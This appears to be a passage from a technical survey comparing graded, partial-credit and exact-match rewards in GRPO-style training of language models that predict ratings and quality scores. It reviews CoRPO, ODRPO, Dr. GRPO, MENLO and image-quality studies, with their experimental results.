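Suppose the gold rating is 4, and one forecast gives 60% to 3 and 40% to 4, while another gives 60% to 1 and 40% to 4. Both have a Brier score of 0.36, but their CRPS values are 0.09 and 0.27, so CRPS penalizes the second three times as much. If a forecast puts all its probability on one grade, $1-\text{CRPS}$ is the linear reward $1-e/4$ from earlier and $1-\text{Brier}$ is exact match. The two rules therefore extend those rewards to policies that spread probability over several grades.

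Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPU Forecasters*, compared these rewards directly. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, to predict how much faster a GPU program would run than a reference version. They divided the possible speedups into eight ordered bins, and the model gave a probability for each. One run rewarded the model only for predicting the correct bin, and two others added $1-\text{CRPS}$ or $1-\text{Brier}$ to that reward. An unreadable forecast earned zero.

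The table shows the untrained model's results on 480 programs and the change after each kind of training. "Speedup recovered" measures how close a user would get to the fastest program by testing only those the model ranks highest. Forecast error is the average gap between the measured speedup and the most probable bin.

| Reward | Speedup recovered (points) | Calibration error | Forecast error |
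| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 82.88 | 0.441 | 0.643 |
| Exact bin | −1.29 | −0.031 | +0.118 |
| Exact bin and CRPS | −1.05 | −0.025 | +0.100 |
| Exact bin and Brier | +2.06 | −0.106 | +0.130 |

The Brier reward gave the best ranking and calibration, although it ignores the order of the bins. Khan and colleagues had expected CRPS to give better rankings. The difference in ranking is weak evidence because the untrained model's result had a standard deviation of 3.85 points across repeats, but the improvement in calibration is much larger than the variation between repeats. CRPS may have had a weaker effect because of its scale. For a forecast that puts 60% on the bin next to the right one, the Brier score is 0.36 and the CRPS is only about 0.05, so CRPS has less influence alongside an exact-bin reward of 1.

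All three rewards made the single best guess worse, by 16% to 20%. CRPS worsened it the least, but it treats the bins as equally spaced, and they are not equally spaced in the original units, which the forecast error uses. Each bin covers a factor of about 1.4, so missing by one bin is an error of about 0.4 near a speedup of 1 and about 1.7 near a speedup of 4. A reward meant to reduce error in the original units has to take those units into account.

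### Token access, long numbers and coarse steps

Computing the expected score requires the probabilities of the digit tokens. Anyone training an open-weight model has them, but a user of the finished model may receive only text. That user can still average the digits from several runs, though this takes more compute. If the model writes out a probability as text, the user doesn't need the token probabilities.

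Reasoning can also make digit probabilities less useful. Damani and colleagues tried measuring confidence by the probability of the answer tokens. The model had usually reached an answer in its reasoning, so these probabilities were close to 1, and calibration error was 0.36. They still separated right answers from wrong ones better than the other measures compared on HotpotQA. For REAL, a rollout whose reasoning ends with "this essay deserves a 4" will have an expected score very close to 4, which leaves only small differences to compare.

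The formula for the expected score covers only single digits, so longer numbers are harder to handle. Zhang and colleagues suggest rescaling a range such as 1 to 100 to the range 0 to 9 for training and converting the prediction back afterwards. The squared error works with a rescaled target such as 4.18, but the bonus for the gold digit does not, because no digit equals 4.18. Quantities with long tails are even harder to rescale. If 3,752 minutes became 9, the median transit delay of 13 minutes would become 0.03, and neighbouring digits would be about 417 minutes apart. Logarithmic bins, like those for the speedups, avoid this problem.

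A model that writes probabilities may also have to round them, either to whole percentages or to steps of ten percentage points. Tan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the best allowed value for a reward like RLCR's is then one of the two on either side of the true probability. With steps of ten percentage points, rounding to the nearer value raises the expected Brier score by at most 0.0025. A bigger problem is that coarse steps bring back ties. If every rollout in a group gives the same answer with 80% confidence, they all get the same reward and the group provides no training signal.

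## How does comparing answers within a group change a graded reward?

GRPO scores each answer against its group, so the effect of partial credit depends on the other answers to the same item. When the gold rating is 4, a prediction of 3 can get a positive or a negative advantage. A gap of 0.02 grades can have as much effect as a gap of 3 grades.

### Partial credit after normalisation

A designer who distrusts partial credit might give a prediction one grade off a reward of 0.01 instead of 0.5, while still giving 1 for an exact prediction. In a group that contains an exact prediction, near misses then get almost the same advantage as other wrong answers, as intended. But if the true grade is 4 and the group has four 3s and four 2s, the 3s get +1 and the 2s get −1 whether the partial credit is 0.5 or 0.01. This is because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any factor that all the differences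 in the group share.

Tiny differences between predictions grow in the same way. Suppose the model can answer in decimals, and half the group answers 3.00 and the other half 3.02. The linear rewards are 0.750 and 0.755, their standard deviation is 0.0025, and the advantages are −1 and +1. A group split evenly between 1 and 4 gets the same advantages, although its rewards differ by 0.75.

The push towards 3.02 is in the right direction but too strong for such a small difference. It applies to all the reasoning in those four rollouts, which is probably no better than the reasoning in the other four. Whole-number ratings limit the problem because different ratings are at least one grade apart. Decimal quality scores, REAL's expected scores and judges' grades averaged over probabilities have no such minimum gap. The small constant in the denominator helps little, since a value of 0.0001 would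 only reduce the advantages from ±1 to ±0.96.

### When every answer is wrong

Suppose eight rollouts from the harsh policy predict ratings of 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and the gold rating is 4. Under exact match, every rollout would get a reward of 0, so all the advantages would be zero. Under the linear reward, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.177, which gives the advantages in the third column below.

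| Prediction | Linear reward | GRPO advantage | Reward minus group mean | Reward minus a baseline of 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 (two rollouts) | 0.75 | +1.41 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| 2 (four rollouts) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 1 (two rollouts) | 0.25 | −1.41 | −0.25 | −0.55 |

The wrong answer 3 gets +1.41, about twice the +0.73 it got in the earlier group that contained a 4. A near miss is therefore reinforced most strongly when no rollout in the group is correct.

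In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that training should never give a failed answer a positive advantage. They trained Qwen3-8B to compare a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem and rate each −2, −1, 1 or 2 according to how likely it was to be correct. The reward was 1 for rating the correct solution much higher, 0.5 for rating it slightly higher, −1 for a tie or a slight preference for the wrong solution, and −2 for a strong preference for the wrong one. In one rollout, the model rated the correct solution −1 and the incorrect one 1. Its reward was −1, but the group's mean reward was −1.125, so the rollout got an advantage of +0.125 before any division by the standard deviation. In a batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of the rollouts failed but still got positive advantages.

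The objection is convincing in this example. The model chose the wrong solution for a false reason, and the update would make the model more likely to give that reason again. Being less confident in a wrong choice does not help the model find the error in its reasoning.

On an ordered scale, a near miss can be progress. If the correct rating is 4, the reasoning behind a 3 may help the policy find the 4. Once 4s appear, the comparison within the group stops favoring 3s, so no special rule is needed. In a group of seven 3s and one 4, for example, each 3 gets a normalized advantage of −0.38. The risk is that the policy settles on 3 before it has sampled enough 4s.

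Garg and colleagues limit their rule to tasks where correctness is objective and the reward is poorly calibrated, meaning its values do not reliably show how good an answer is. Predicting an essay grade usually meets neither condition, because teachers disagree and the distance reward measures closeness directly. The rule fits better if only one boundary on the scale matters. If grades of 4 and above win a scholarship, predicting 3 for a winning essay leads to the same wrong decision as predicting 1.

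### What a correctness baseline does

CoRPO replaces the group's mean with

$$b = \max(R_{\text{min}},\ \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)),$$

where $R_{\text{min}}$ is the lowest reward that counts as correct, and each advantage is $r_i - b$. In a weak group, every failed answer gets a negative advantage, but worse failures still get larger penalties. In a group whose mean is above $R_{\text{min}}$, the baseline is the mean again, and correct answers compete with each other. Garg and colleagues set $R_{\text{min}}$ to 0 for the comparison task.

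The last column of the table above applies this to the running example with $R_{\text{min}} = 0.8$. The threshold has to be below 1 even if only a 4 counts as correct, because a threshold of 1 would make the baseline always 1, and a correct answer could never get a positive advantage.

A negative advantage does not necessarily make an answer less likely. Suppose the policy writes only a grade, with no reasoning. When training pushes down the sampled grades, softmax shares the freed probability among all the grades. Averaged over the eight rollouts, CoRPO's advantages change the raw scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in proportion to −0.078, 0, +0.063 and +0.015. With the group mean as the baseline and no division by the standard deviation, the changes are −0.063, 0, +0.063 and 0. The raw score of 3 rises equally in both cases. The main difference is that CoRPO also slightly raises the score of 4, which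 none of the rollouts produced.

CoRPO's average effect is also closer to GRPO's than the signs of its advantages suggest. If an item's group means always fall below the threshold, the baseline is constant, which leaves the average policy gradient unchanged. CoRPO then moves the policy away from failures in the same average direction as training that subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Individual updates still differ, and the average direction can also differ on items whose group means fall on both sides of the threshold.

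The experiments compare accuracy averaged over 16 attempts per question. Each model trained on one subject and took tests in both.

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% |

CoRPO was slightly worse in the training subject and slightly better in the other. Garg and colleagues interpret this as better generalisation, but the test sets contained only 196 coding and 157 mathematics questions, so a 1.5-point difference is about two or three questions. CoRPO also progressed more slowly on hard coding questions. Halfway through training, it had solved 75.6% of them at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 87.0% for GRPO. By the end, the figures were 80.9% and 81.7%. One would expect this slower progress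 because CoRPO withholds positive advantages from partial successes.

In a separate comparison, CoRPO's average accuracy in the training subject was 56% when the model rated solutions on the four-value scale and 37% when it used integers from 0 to 10. Garg and colleagues suggest that the finer scale did worse because small amounts of partial credit produced weak gradients.

*GDEPO* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite mistake, in which a correct answer gets a negative advantage. This can happen when the reward includes qualities besides correctness, such as the brevity of a mathematical proof. GDEPO lets correctness alone set the advantage's sign, and the other qualities change only its size. The method makes sense for proofs that a program can verify. For ratings, it would need a strict boundary between right and wrong, so near misses would again never get a positive advantage.

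### Splitting a grade into pass-or-fail thresholds

When a judge supplies the grades, one noisy grade can change the advantage of every response in its group. Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model grade eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts on a scale of 1 to 10, repeating each grade 16 times. The median Kendall's W was 0.614, where 1 means the repeated rankings agree completely and 0 means they do not agree at all. For some responses, the standard deviation of the repeated grades was about 4.5, nearly half the scale.

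Suppose three answers get an 8, four get a 7, and an eighth answer that deserves a 7 gets a 1 by mistake. GRPO gives the 8s an advantage of +0.63 and the 7s +0.17. Without the mistake, they would have received +1.29 and −0.77. The mistake shrinks the gap between their advantages and changes the 7s' advantage from negative to positive.

ODRPO treats each grade as a series of pass-or-fail tests: did the answer get at least a 2, at least a 3, and so on? It normalises each test separately and adds up the results:

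$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\frac{\mathbf 1[r_i \ge k]-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}, \qquad \sigma_k=\sqrt{\mu_k(1-\mu_k)}.$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the share of the group that reached grade $k$, and $w_k$ is a weight. A test contributes nothing if all the answers pass it or all fail it.

At the threshold of 8, three answers pass and five fail, whether the misjudged answer got a 7 or a 1. This threshold contributes +1.29 to each pass and −0.77 to each failure. The mistake affects only the thresholds from 2 to 7, where seven answers pass and one fails. With all weights equal to 1, the totals are +3.56 for each 8, +1.49 for each 7 and −16.65 for the misjudged answer. The gap between an 8 and a 7 is 2.07, the same as without the mistake, whereas under GRPO the mistake shrinks it to 0.46.

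The misjudged answer gets a very large penalty because it fails six tests in a row. If the algorithm then divided the totals by the group's own standard deviation, the 8s would get +0.56, the 7s +0.23 and the misjudged answer −2.62, which is no improvement on GRPO. Patel and colleagues instead normalise across the whole batch, so one bad group has less effect on how its own totals are scaled. They also try two weightings. Gini weighting gives more weight to thresholds that about half the group passes, and Gini-Median weighting also reduces the weight of thresholds below the group's median grade. With Gini-Median weighting and the totals rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the 8s would get +0.96, the 7s −0.16 and the misjudged answer −2.26.

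For rating prediction, the tests would be whether the error is at most two grades, at most one, or zero. The earlier group of one 4, two 3s, four 2s and one 1 would get rescaled advantages of +1.96, +0.59, −0.35 and −1.73, close to GRPO's +1.90, +0.73, −0.44 and −1.60, so near misses would still get positive advantages. The method makes more difference when rewards differ only slightly. For continuous rewards, Patel and colleagues multiply each test's contribution by the distance between neighbouring rewards, so predictions of 3.00 and 3.02 get −0.005 and +0.005 before batch normalisation, instead of −1 and +1.

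The experiments trained models with grades from the noisy judge, then measured factual accuracy, response quality and instruction following. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 0.469 with GRPO, 0.475 with Gini weights and 0.481 with Gini-Median weights. Equal weights gave 0.478, so most of the gain did not need special weighting. Across two model sizes and two base algorithms, average scores rose by a relative 1.2% to 3.3%, although instruction following got worse in some runs. The reward in the plain GRPO run crashed about 60% of the way through training, while the ODRPO runs remained stable.

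Grading each answer several times would average out the noise but take more compute. Patel and colleagues tested repeated grading with MaxRL, a relative of GRPO that divides by the mean reward instead of the standard deviation. On response quality, ODRPO reached 0.572 with one grade per answer, while MaxRL reached 0.546 with the most common of 16 grades. These results concern judges' grades, so they do not show whether ODRPO improves predictions of human ratings.

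Patel and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for splitting grades. With three or more reward levels, GRPO's average update may not be the gradient of any single objective, so there may be no quantity that training steadily increases. With very large groups, equal weights and no batch normalisation, ODRPO increases

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\sum_{m=2}^{K} \Delta_m \arcsin\sqrt{P_m},$$

where $P_m$ is the probability of reaching level $m$ and $\Delta_m$ is the step from the level below. As Patel and colleagues acknowledge, batch normalisation and Gini-Median weighting both break this guarantee, so it does not explain the results of the runs that used them.

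### How a small bonus can take over

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, studied a case in which amplified partial rewards led a model away from its task. The models acted in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. In each episode, the agent had up to 50 steps and earned 10 for success or 0 for failure. At each step, it also predicted some features of what it would see next, such as its location, and earned a bonus of 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy since the previous step. The bonuses in an episode could total at most 0.1, one hundredth of the reward for success.

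Group normalisation removes that limit when every episode in a group fails. Write $C$ for the shared task reward, $s_i$ for the prediction score that earns the bonus, and $\lambda$ for its weight. If the bonus is the main source of differences, the advantage is

$$\frac{(C+\lambda s_i)-(C+\lambda\bar s)}{\lambda\,\sigma_s}=\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s},$$

where $\bar s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. The weight cancels. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 and measured advantages of about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2 in size, and all three runs collapsed. Across the experiments, advantages in these groups reached 5 to 9 in either direction, compared with about 0.1 without the division.

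Such large values were possible because the training code normalised over every step of the four episodes in a group, up to 200 rewards in all. With one reward for each of eight rollouts, no GRPO advantage can exceed 2.65. The amplification then led to collapse through a loop:

1. Early in training, the agent fails most tasks, so many groups contain no success.
2. The rewards in those groups differ mainly in the prediction bonus.
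3. Division by the standard deviation turns these small differences into large advantages.
4. The update favours behaviour with predictable results, so the agent returns to familiar places and repeats its actions.
5. It completes fewer tasks, which leaves more groups without a success and gives the bonus still more influence.

At the end of the loop, prediction accuracy was 100% and success was zero. The bonus no longer varied, and the agent had no successful episodes to learn from. A collapsed agent that Wang examined visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy agent of the same size, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21%. In the run with groups of eight, the share of groups without a success rose to 100% and stayed there.

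Larger groups did not prevent this. When the total number of episodes was held constant, success fell to zero at step 85 with groups of 4, step 135 with groups of 8 and step 80 with groups of 16. The table compares remedies on a 4-billion-parameter model, using the last six checks during training and a larger test of 140 games.

| Training | Success in last six checks | Success in 140 games |
| --- | --- | --- |
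| GRPO, no bonus | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| GRPO with bonus | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Bonus, dropping groups without a success | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| Bonus, no division by standard deviation | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| No bonus, no division by standard deviation | 52.6% | 57.9% |

Leaving out the division prevented the collapse, but training with the bonus still did no better than training without it. When Wang removed the division from a run that had already collapsed, success stayed at zero for all 50 further steps. PPO and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out do not divide by the spread of a group, and neither collapsed when trained with the bonus.

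In another run, Wang replaced the prediction bonus with random numbers of the same variance. Success fell to 23.4% but not to zero, presumably because the agent could not learn to control the numbers. Amplified noise was therefore harmful on its own, and a signal the agent could control made the damage much worse. Most of these comparisons used one run per condition, and all the main ones used Qwen3 models, so the exact percentages are less certain than the collapse. The collapse occurred in every run that kept the bonus and the division without a safeguard.

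In rating prediction, a distance reward measures the task itself, so amplifying it in a group with no exact match still moves the policy towards the gold rating. Amplification becomes a danger when the trainer adds a small reward for something else. If a trainer uses exact match and adds 0.01 for a short answer, length alone would determine the advantages in the roughly two thirds of the harsh policy's groups that contain no 4. Reducing the bonus to 0.001 would barely change those advantages. A distance reward makes such groups rarer, but length would still determine the advantages in any group where all eight answers were 3.

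### Leaving out the division

The simplest way to keep small differences small is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed this as part of Dr. GRPO. It argued that dividing by each question's standard deviation gives questions unequal weights, which it calls a difficulty bias. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing each response's loss by its length, a division that weakens the penalty per token for long, bad answers. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Dr. GRPO also drops the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

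Bay and Yearick give an exact formula for the difficulty bias with exact-match rewards. With very large groups, GRPO increases $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of the hit probability $p$. Its slope is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 4.6 at $p=0.05$ and 2 at $p=0.5$. Compared with maximising the average hit rate, GRPO therefore gives the harsh policy's item ($p=0.05$) 2.3 times as much weight relative to an item answered correctly half the time.

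With graded rewards, a group's weight depends on how much its predictions differ. GRPO divides each deviation by the group's standard deviation, which multiplies the deviations by 400 in the group of 3.00 and 3.02 but by only 2.7 in the group split between 1 and 4. Dr. GRPO omits this division, so the advantages are ±0.0025 and ±0.375, and the second group has much more influence. The two 3s in the group without a hit still get +0.25, however, because Dr. GRPO changes the size of a near miss's advantage but not its sign. CoRPO does change the sign.

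This makes the reward's scale matter again. A partial credit of 0.01 now has a much smaller effect than one of 0.5, but items with large errors can dominate a batch, as the 3,752-minute transit disruption did under squared error. A linear reward on a 1-to-5 scale limits that imbalance because no two rewards can differ by more than 1. Small but meaningful improvements also get less weight, which could slow training when predictions are already within a few tenths of a grade.

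On ordinary mathematics problems, removing the division seems to matter little, at least early in training. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 80 steps and found accuracy of 0.529 and 0.544 in two Dr. GRPO runs, against 0.526 for standard GRPO. This difference was no larger than the variation between runs. The effect is clearer when outcomes are uncertain, as Turtel and colleagues found with overconfident forecasts. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* also found overconfidence under GRPO with a log-likelihood reward, while PPO and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out kept the models well calibrated.

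## Do graded rewards beat exact-match rewards in experiments?

Published comparisons mostly favour graded rewards, but the gains on ratings are small, and some comparisons found no gain or a loss. For example, Zhang and colleagues' judge, described earlier, did no better with squared error on the written digit than with exact match. The case for partial credit is stronger on tasks where exactly correct answers are rare, such as predicting a delay in minutes or writing a software patch. Many studies compare a graded reward with a tolerance band instead of exact match, or change several things at once, so it is often hard to tell how much of an improvement comes from partial credit.

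### Half credit for one grade off

In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test on a five-point scale. They collected pairs of chatbot responses in 47 language varieties, and native speakers rated each response from 1 to 5 for qualities such as fluency and tone. The researchers then used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to reason about both responses and rate each one.

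The basic reward gave 1 point for each rating that matched the gold rating. A second component, called reward smoothing, gave half a point for a rating that was off by one. A third added 1 point if the two predicted ratings put the responses in the right order, or tied them when the gold ratings tied. Malformed answers lost points under every version.

| Reward | Macro-F1 | Preference accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
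| Untrained model | 35.46 | 57.13 |
| Exact match | 37.11 | 58.27 |
| Exact match and half credit | 37.30 | 51.47 |
| Exact match and preference bonus | 37.05 | 60.48 |
| All three | 39.44 | 60.02 |

Macro-F1 measures how well the model identifies each of the five grades, with rare grades weighted the same as common ones and no partial credit. Preference accuracy is the share of pairs for which the predicted ratings imply the right winner, or tie when the gold ratings tie.

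Half credit alone hardly changed Macro-F1 and reduced preference accuracy by 6.8 points, to below that of the untrained model. When added to the preference bonus, half credit raised Macro-F1 by 2.4 points and lowered preference accuracy by 0.5 points. The test set has roughly 1,770 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The choice of test pairs could explain the 0.5-point drop but not the 6.8-point drop. The comparison gives one result per reward on one model, so it does not show how much results would vary between training runs.

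Half credit may hurt preferences because it makes the middle of an uncertain range more attractive. Suppose the policy assigns probabilities of 30%, 25% and 45% to gold ratings of 3, 4 and 5 for the first response, and 45%, 25% and 30% for the second. Assume the two ratings are independent.

| Reward | Best ratings for the two responses | Chance that the implied preference is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
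| Exact match | 5 and 3 | 43% |
| Exact match and half credit | 4 and 4 | 33% |
| Exact match, half credit and preference bonus | 5 and 4, or 4 and 3 | 43% |

Under half credit, a rating of 4 earns 0.625 on average for either response, more than any other rating, so the policy gives both a 4 even though it estimates that they differ in quality. With the bonus, it earns more by rating them differently again. This can be only part of the explanation, because half credit also reduces exact hits in the example, whereas Macro-F1 did not fall in the experiment.

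Other choices mattered more than the shape of the reward. Before any training, asking Qwen3-4B to rate both responses together instead of one at a time raised Macro-F1 from 23.06 to 35.46. Supervised training on the ratings alone, without reasoning, lowered it to 33.44. The full reward also did little to improve ratings of whether a response gets local facts right, one of the four qualities that Whitehouse and colleagues studied. Training on that quality alone raised Macro-F1 by 0.6 points, and training on all four together could lower it. Partial credit cannot supply local facts that the model lacks, and Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that search or other tools may be necessary.

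### Asking why the grade is not one lower or higher

The essay-scoring study by Jin and colleagues addresses a related problem they call adjacent confusion, in which the model often gives the grade just above or below the right one. Their method, Adjacent Contrastive Reasoning (ACR), requires the model to explain why the essay should not receive the next lower or next higher score before it gives a final score. In the running example, a model inclined to answer 3 would have to argue against both 2 and 4, and could change its answer if its argument against 4 is weak.

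Jin and colleagues call the neighbouring scores hard negatives, meaning wrong answers that are difficult to tell from the right one. ACR changes only what the model writes, not how its score is rewarded. The score reward is the negative absolute error divided by a constant and by the length of the essay's scale, so a near miss still earns more than a distant one. The study therefore offers no evidence for penalising near misses especially heavily. It also did not train a model with an exact-match reward, so it does not show whether the linear reward was better.

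ACR helped most when the models had no training on the task. With it, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's quadratic weighted kappa rose from 0.430 to 0.462, and Qwen3.7-Max, which had started at 0.446, reached 0.473. Asking only why the score should not be lower raised kappa further, to 0.471 and 0.506 respectively. Both models graded too harshly, and answering this question makes them look for an essay's strengths, so part of the gain probably came from correcting the harshness rather than from distinguishing more finely between grades.

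After reinforcement learning, ACR raised average kappa only slightly, from 0.802 to 0.805, with changes on the eight essay tasks ranging from a loss of 0.018 to a gain of 0.033. Jin and colleagues suggest that training on the score reward already teaches the model to distinguish neighbouring grades. If so, a model can learn to tell a 3 from a 4 even when the reward gives partial credit for near misses.

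### Image scores and the tolerance band

Image-quality datasets usually label each image with a mean opinion score, the average of many people's ratings. Exact match is a poor reward for predicting these averages because they have decimals. A policy that guessed at random among the 401 two-decimal scores from 1.00 to 5.00 would match the label once in 401 attempts on average, and about 98% of its groups of eight guesses would contain no match.

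*Q-Insight* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem with a tolerance band. Its model, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, received a reward of 1 for a score within 0.35 of the mean opinion score and 0 otherwise. The same random policy would land in this band about 17% of the time, and only about 22% of its groups would give no learning signal. The band removes most of the sparsity without partial credit. Li and colleagues preferred an all-or-nothing reward because it avoids extremely large or small values.

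They trained on about 7,000 images from the KonIQ dataset and tested on KonIQ and six other datasets. Bands of six widths gave the following Pearson correlations, averaged over the seven datasets.

| Half-width of the band | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average Pearson correlation | 0.797 | 0.807 | 0.805 | 0.806 | 0.796 | 0.808 |

There is no trend, although the widest band covers a quarter of the scale. Training the model to also identify the type and severity of an image's distortion had a larger effect, raising the average from 0.765 to 0.806.

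The width of the band may matter little because the average reward changes smoothly when the policy cannot tell similar images apart. Suppose many images look alike to the policy, and their gold scores are spread evenly from 3.0 to 4.0. With a half-width of 0.35, answering 3.5 earns a reward on about 70% of them, answering 3.2 on 55%, and answering 3.0 on 35%. Each reward is still 0 or 1, but the average rises towards the middle of the range. The policy can therefore learn a fairly precise answer from a coarse reward, provided it sees enough similar items. The experiment shows that the width of a band is unimportant within the range of widths tested, but it did not compare bands with exact match or with a reward that falls with distance, so it does not show whether graded rewards work better.

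### Grading comparisons between images

A reward can also depend on whether the model puts two images in the right order. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *VisualQuality-R1*, trained the same base model this way. The model scores every image in a batch six times. Each score $s$ for one image is then compared with the mean score $\bar s'$ for another to estimate the probability that the first image is better:

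$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\bar s'}{\sqrt{v+v'}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $v$ and $v'$ are the variances of the model's six scores for each image. (The original adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) If people rated the first image higher, the reward is $\sqrt p$. If they rated it lower, the reward is $\sqrt{1-p}$. The final reward averages this over all the other images in the batch.

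Wu and colleagues compared this continuous reward with a binary one in the same framework. They trained the models on the KADID-10K dataset and tested them on eight others. The average Spearman correlation was 0.777 with the continuous reward and 0.772 with the binary one, and the average Pearson correlations were 0.814 and 0.809. The Spearman correlation was higher with the continuous reward on six of the eight. This consistency makes a small real benefit plausible, but the results include no measure of variation between runs.

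The continuous reward carries less information about how far a score is from the correct one than its formula might suggest. Suppose people rated one image 4 and another 3, the model's mean score for the second is 3, and its scores for each image have a standard deviation of 0.2. A score of 3.4 for the first image then earns a reward of 0.96, while the correct score of 4 and a score of 5, a full grade too high, both earn almost exactly 1. The reward also becomes more like a binary one as training makes the model's scores more consistent, which Wu and colleagues observed on four datasets. With a standard deviation of 0.05, a score of 3.4 also earns almost exactly 1.

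However, keeping the reward smooth throughout training did not help. One variant fixed both variances at 1, so that a score of 3.4 would receive a reward of about 0.78 no matter how consistent the model became. It reached correlations of 0.770 and 0.799, slightly below those of the binary reward. This variant also averaged the comparisons differently, but that change alone gave 0.774 and 0.805, so fixing the variances accounts for part of the loss. The model's own variances indicate which comparisons are close, and that information seems to have helped more than extra smoothness.

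Comparisons have a clearer advantage when the training data mix several rating scales. KADID-10K rates images from 1 to 5, and SPAQ rates them from 0 to 100. When Wu and colleagues trained on both datasets, their model's average Spearman correlation rose from 0.777 to 0.791. The correlation of a model trained with *Q-Insight*'s tolerance band fell from 0.766 to 0.759, even though they had rescaled all the scores to 1 to 5. Rescaling makes the end points match, but a 3 in one dataset may still mean something different from a 3 in the other. These differences don't affect which of two images from the same dataset is rated higher.

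### Rewarding the size of the gap

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MR-IQA*, kept the comparison between images but made its distance count. Their reward depends on how closely the gap between two predicted scores matches the gap between the mean opinion scores. If $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the mean opinion scores of the two images, the reward for a score $s$ is

$$r = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\big[(s-\bar s')-(\mu-\mu')\big]^2\right),$$

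averaged over the seven other images in a group of eight. In the example above, a score of 4 now earns 1, and scores of 3.4 and 5 earn about 0.84 and 0.61.

They trained three base models on KonIQ with each of three rewards: this margin reward, *Q-Insight*'s tolerance band and *VisualQuality-R1*'s continuous ranking reward. The table gives Pearson correlations averaged over six datasets.

| Base model | Untrained | Tolerance band | Continuous ranking | Margin |
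| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.696 | 0.817 | 0.776 | 0.831 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.770 | 0.801 | 0.791 | 0.823 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.750 | 0.801 | 0.743 | 0.815 |

The margin reward came first with every base model, but the all-or-nothing band beat the continuous ranking reward on Pearson correlation each time. The two were closer on Spearman correlation, with the band ahead on two models and slightly behind on the third. So a continuous reward is not always better than a binary one. The band may have done better on Pearson correlation because that metric depends on distances. The band measures the distance to the gold score, though coarsely, while the ranking reward is a fine measure of the order of two images but mostly ignores the distance between their scores.

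Wu and colleagues had found the opposite when they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on KADID-10K, with the ranking reward beating the band reward by 0.011 on both correlations. The two studies trained on different images and tested on partly different datasets, so the better reward may depend on the data. The 7-billion-parameter band run in *MR-IQA* also used that method's original settings instead of the shared ones.

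The choice between two forms of the margin reward affected correlation more than the choice between the better form and the band. With $\exp(-|z|)$ in place of $\exp(-z^2/2)$, where $z$ is the error in the gap, the smallest model's average Pearson correlation was 0.780, which is 0.051 lower than with the better form and 0.037 lower than with the band. For small errors, $\exp(-z^2/2)$ is close to $1 - z^2/2$, so it behaves like a squared-error reward and favours predicting the mean. That suits both the target, which is a mean, and Pearson correlation, which is highest for a good predictor of the mean. $\exp(-|z|)$ is sharply peaked at zero error and behaves more like an absolute-error reward.

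All these runs used a single random seed, and another of the paper's experiments suggests that results can vary a lot. With groups of six images, the smallest model reached 0.812 when it scored each image four times, 0.824 with six times and 0.781 with eight. More scores per image should give a steadier baseline, so the extra scores are unlikely to have caused the drop of 0.043 from six to eight. If the drop was due to chance, a gain of 0.014 over the band on one model means little. The same ordering on three base models is better evidence, although the three runs share their training data and test sets.

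### When correlation hides an error

Correlation ignores a constant error, so a policy that rated every essay exactly one grade too low would still get a perfect 1. Li, Lin and colleagues show how this relates to the reward. Write $e_i$ for the error on image $i$, $\tilde e_i$ for that error minus the average error, and $\bar s$ and $\bar\mu$ for the average predicted and gold scores over $N$ images. Then

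$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde e_i^{\,2} + N(\bar s-\bar\mu)^2.$$

The first term on the right measures errors in the gaps between images, and the second measures a shift of all the scores together. A distance reward penalises both, while the margin reward penalises only the first. Not penalising the shift may help the model on new datasets, where people use the scale differently, and it does no harm when the researcher measures correlation, which the shift doesn't affect.

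This can be a serious problem when the number itself matters. In one of the paper's examples, two images from an unfamiliar dataset had mean opinion scores of 2.96 and 2.32. The model trained with the margin reward gave them 4.10 and 3.50, so the gap of 0.60 was almost right, but both scores were more than a full point too high. The model trained with the tolerance band gave both images 3.83, which was also far too high and missed the difference between them. The margin model's scores are much more useful for sorting photographs, but a teacher whose system graded essays with the same kind of error would have to correct every mark.

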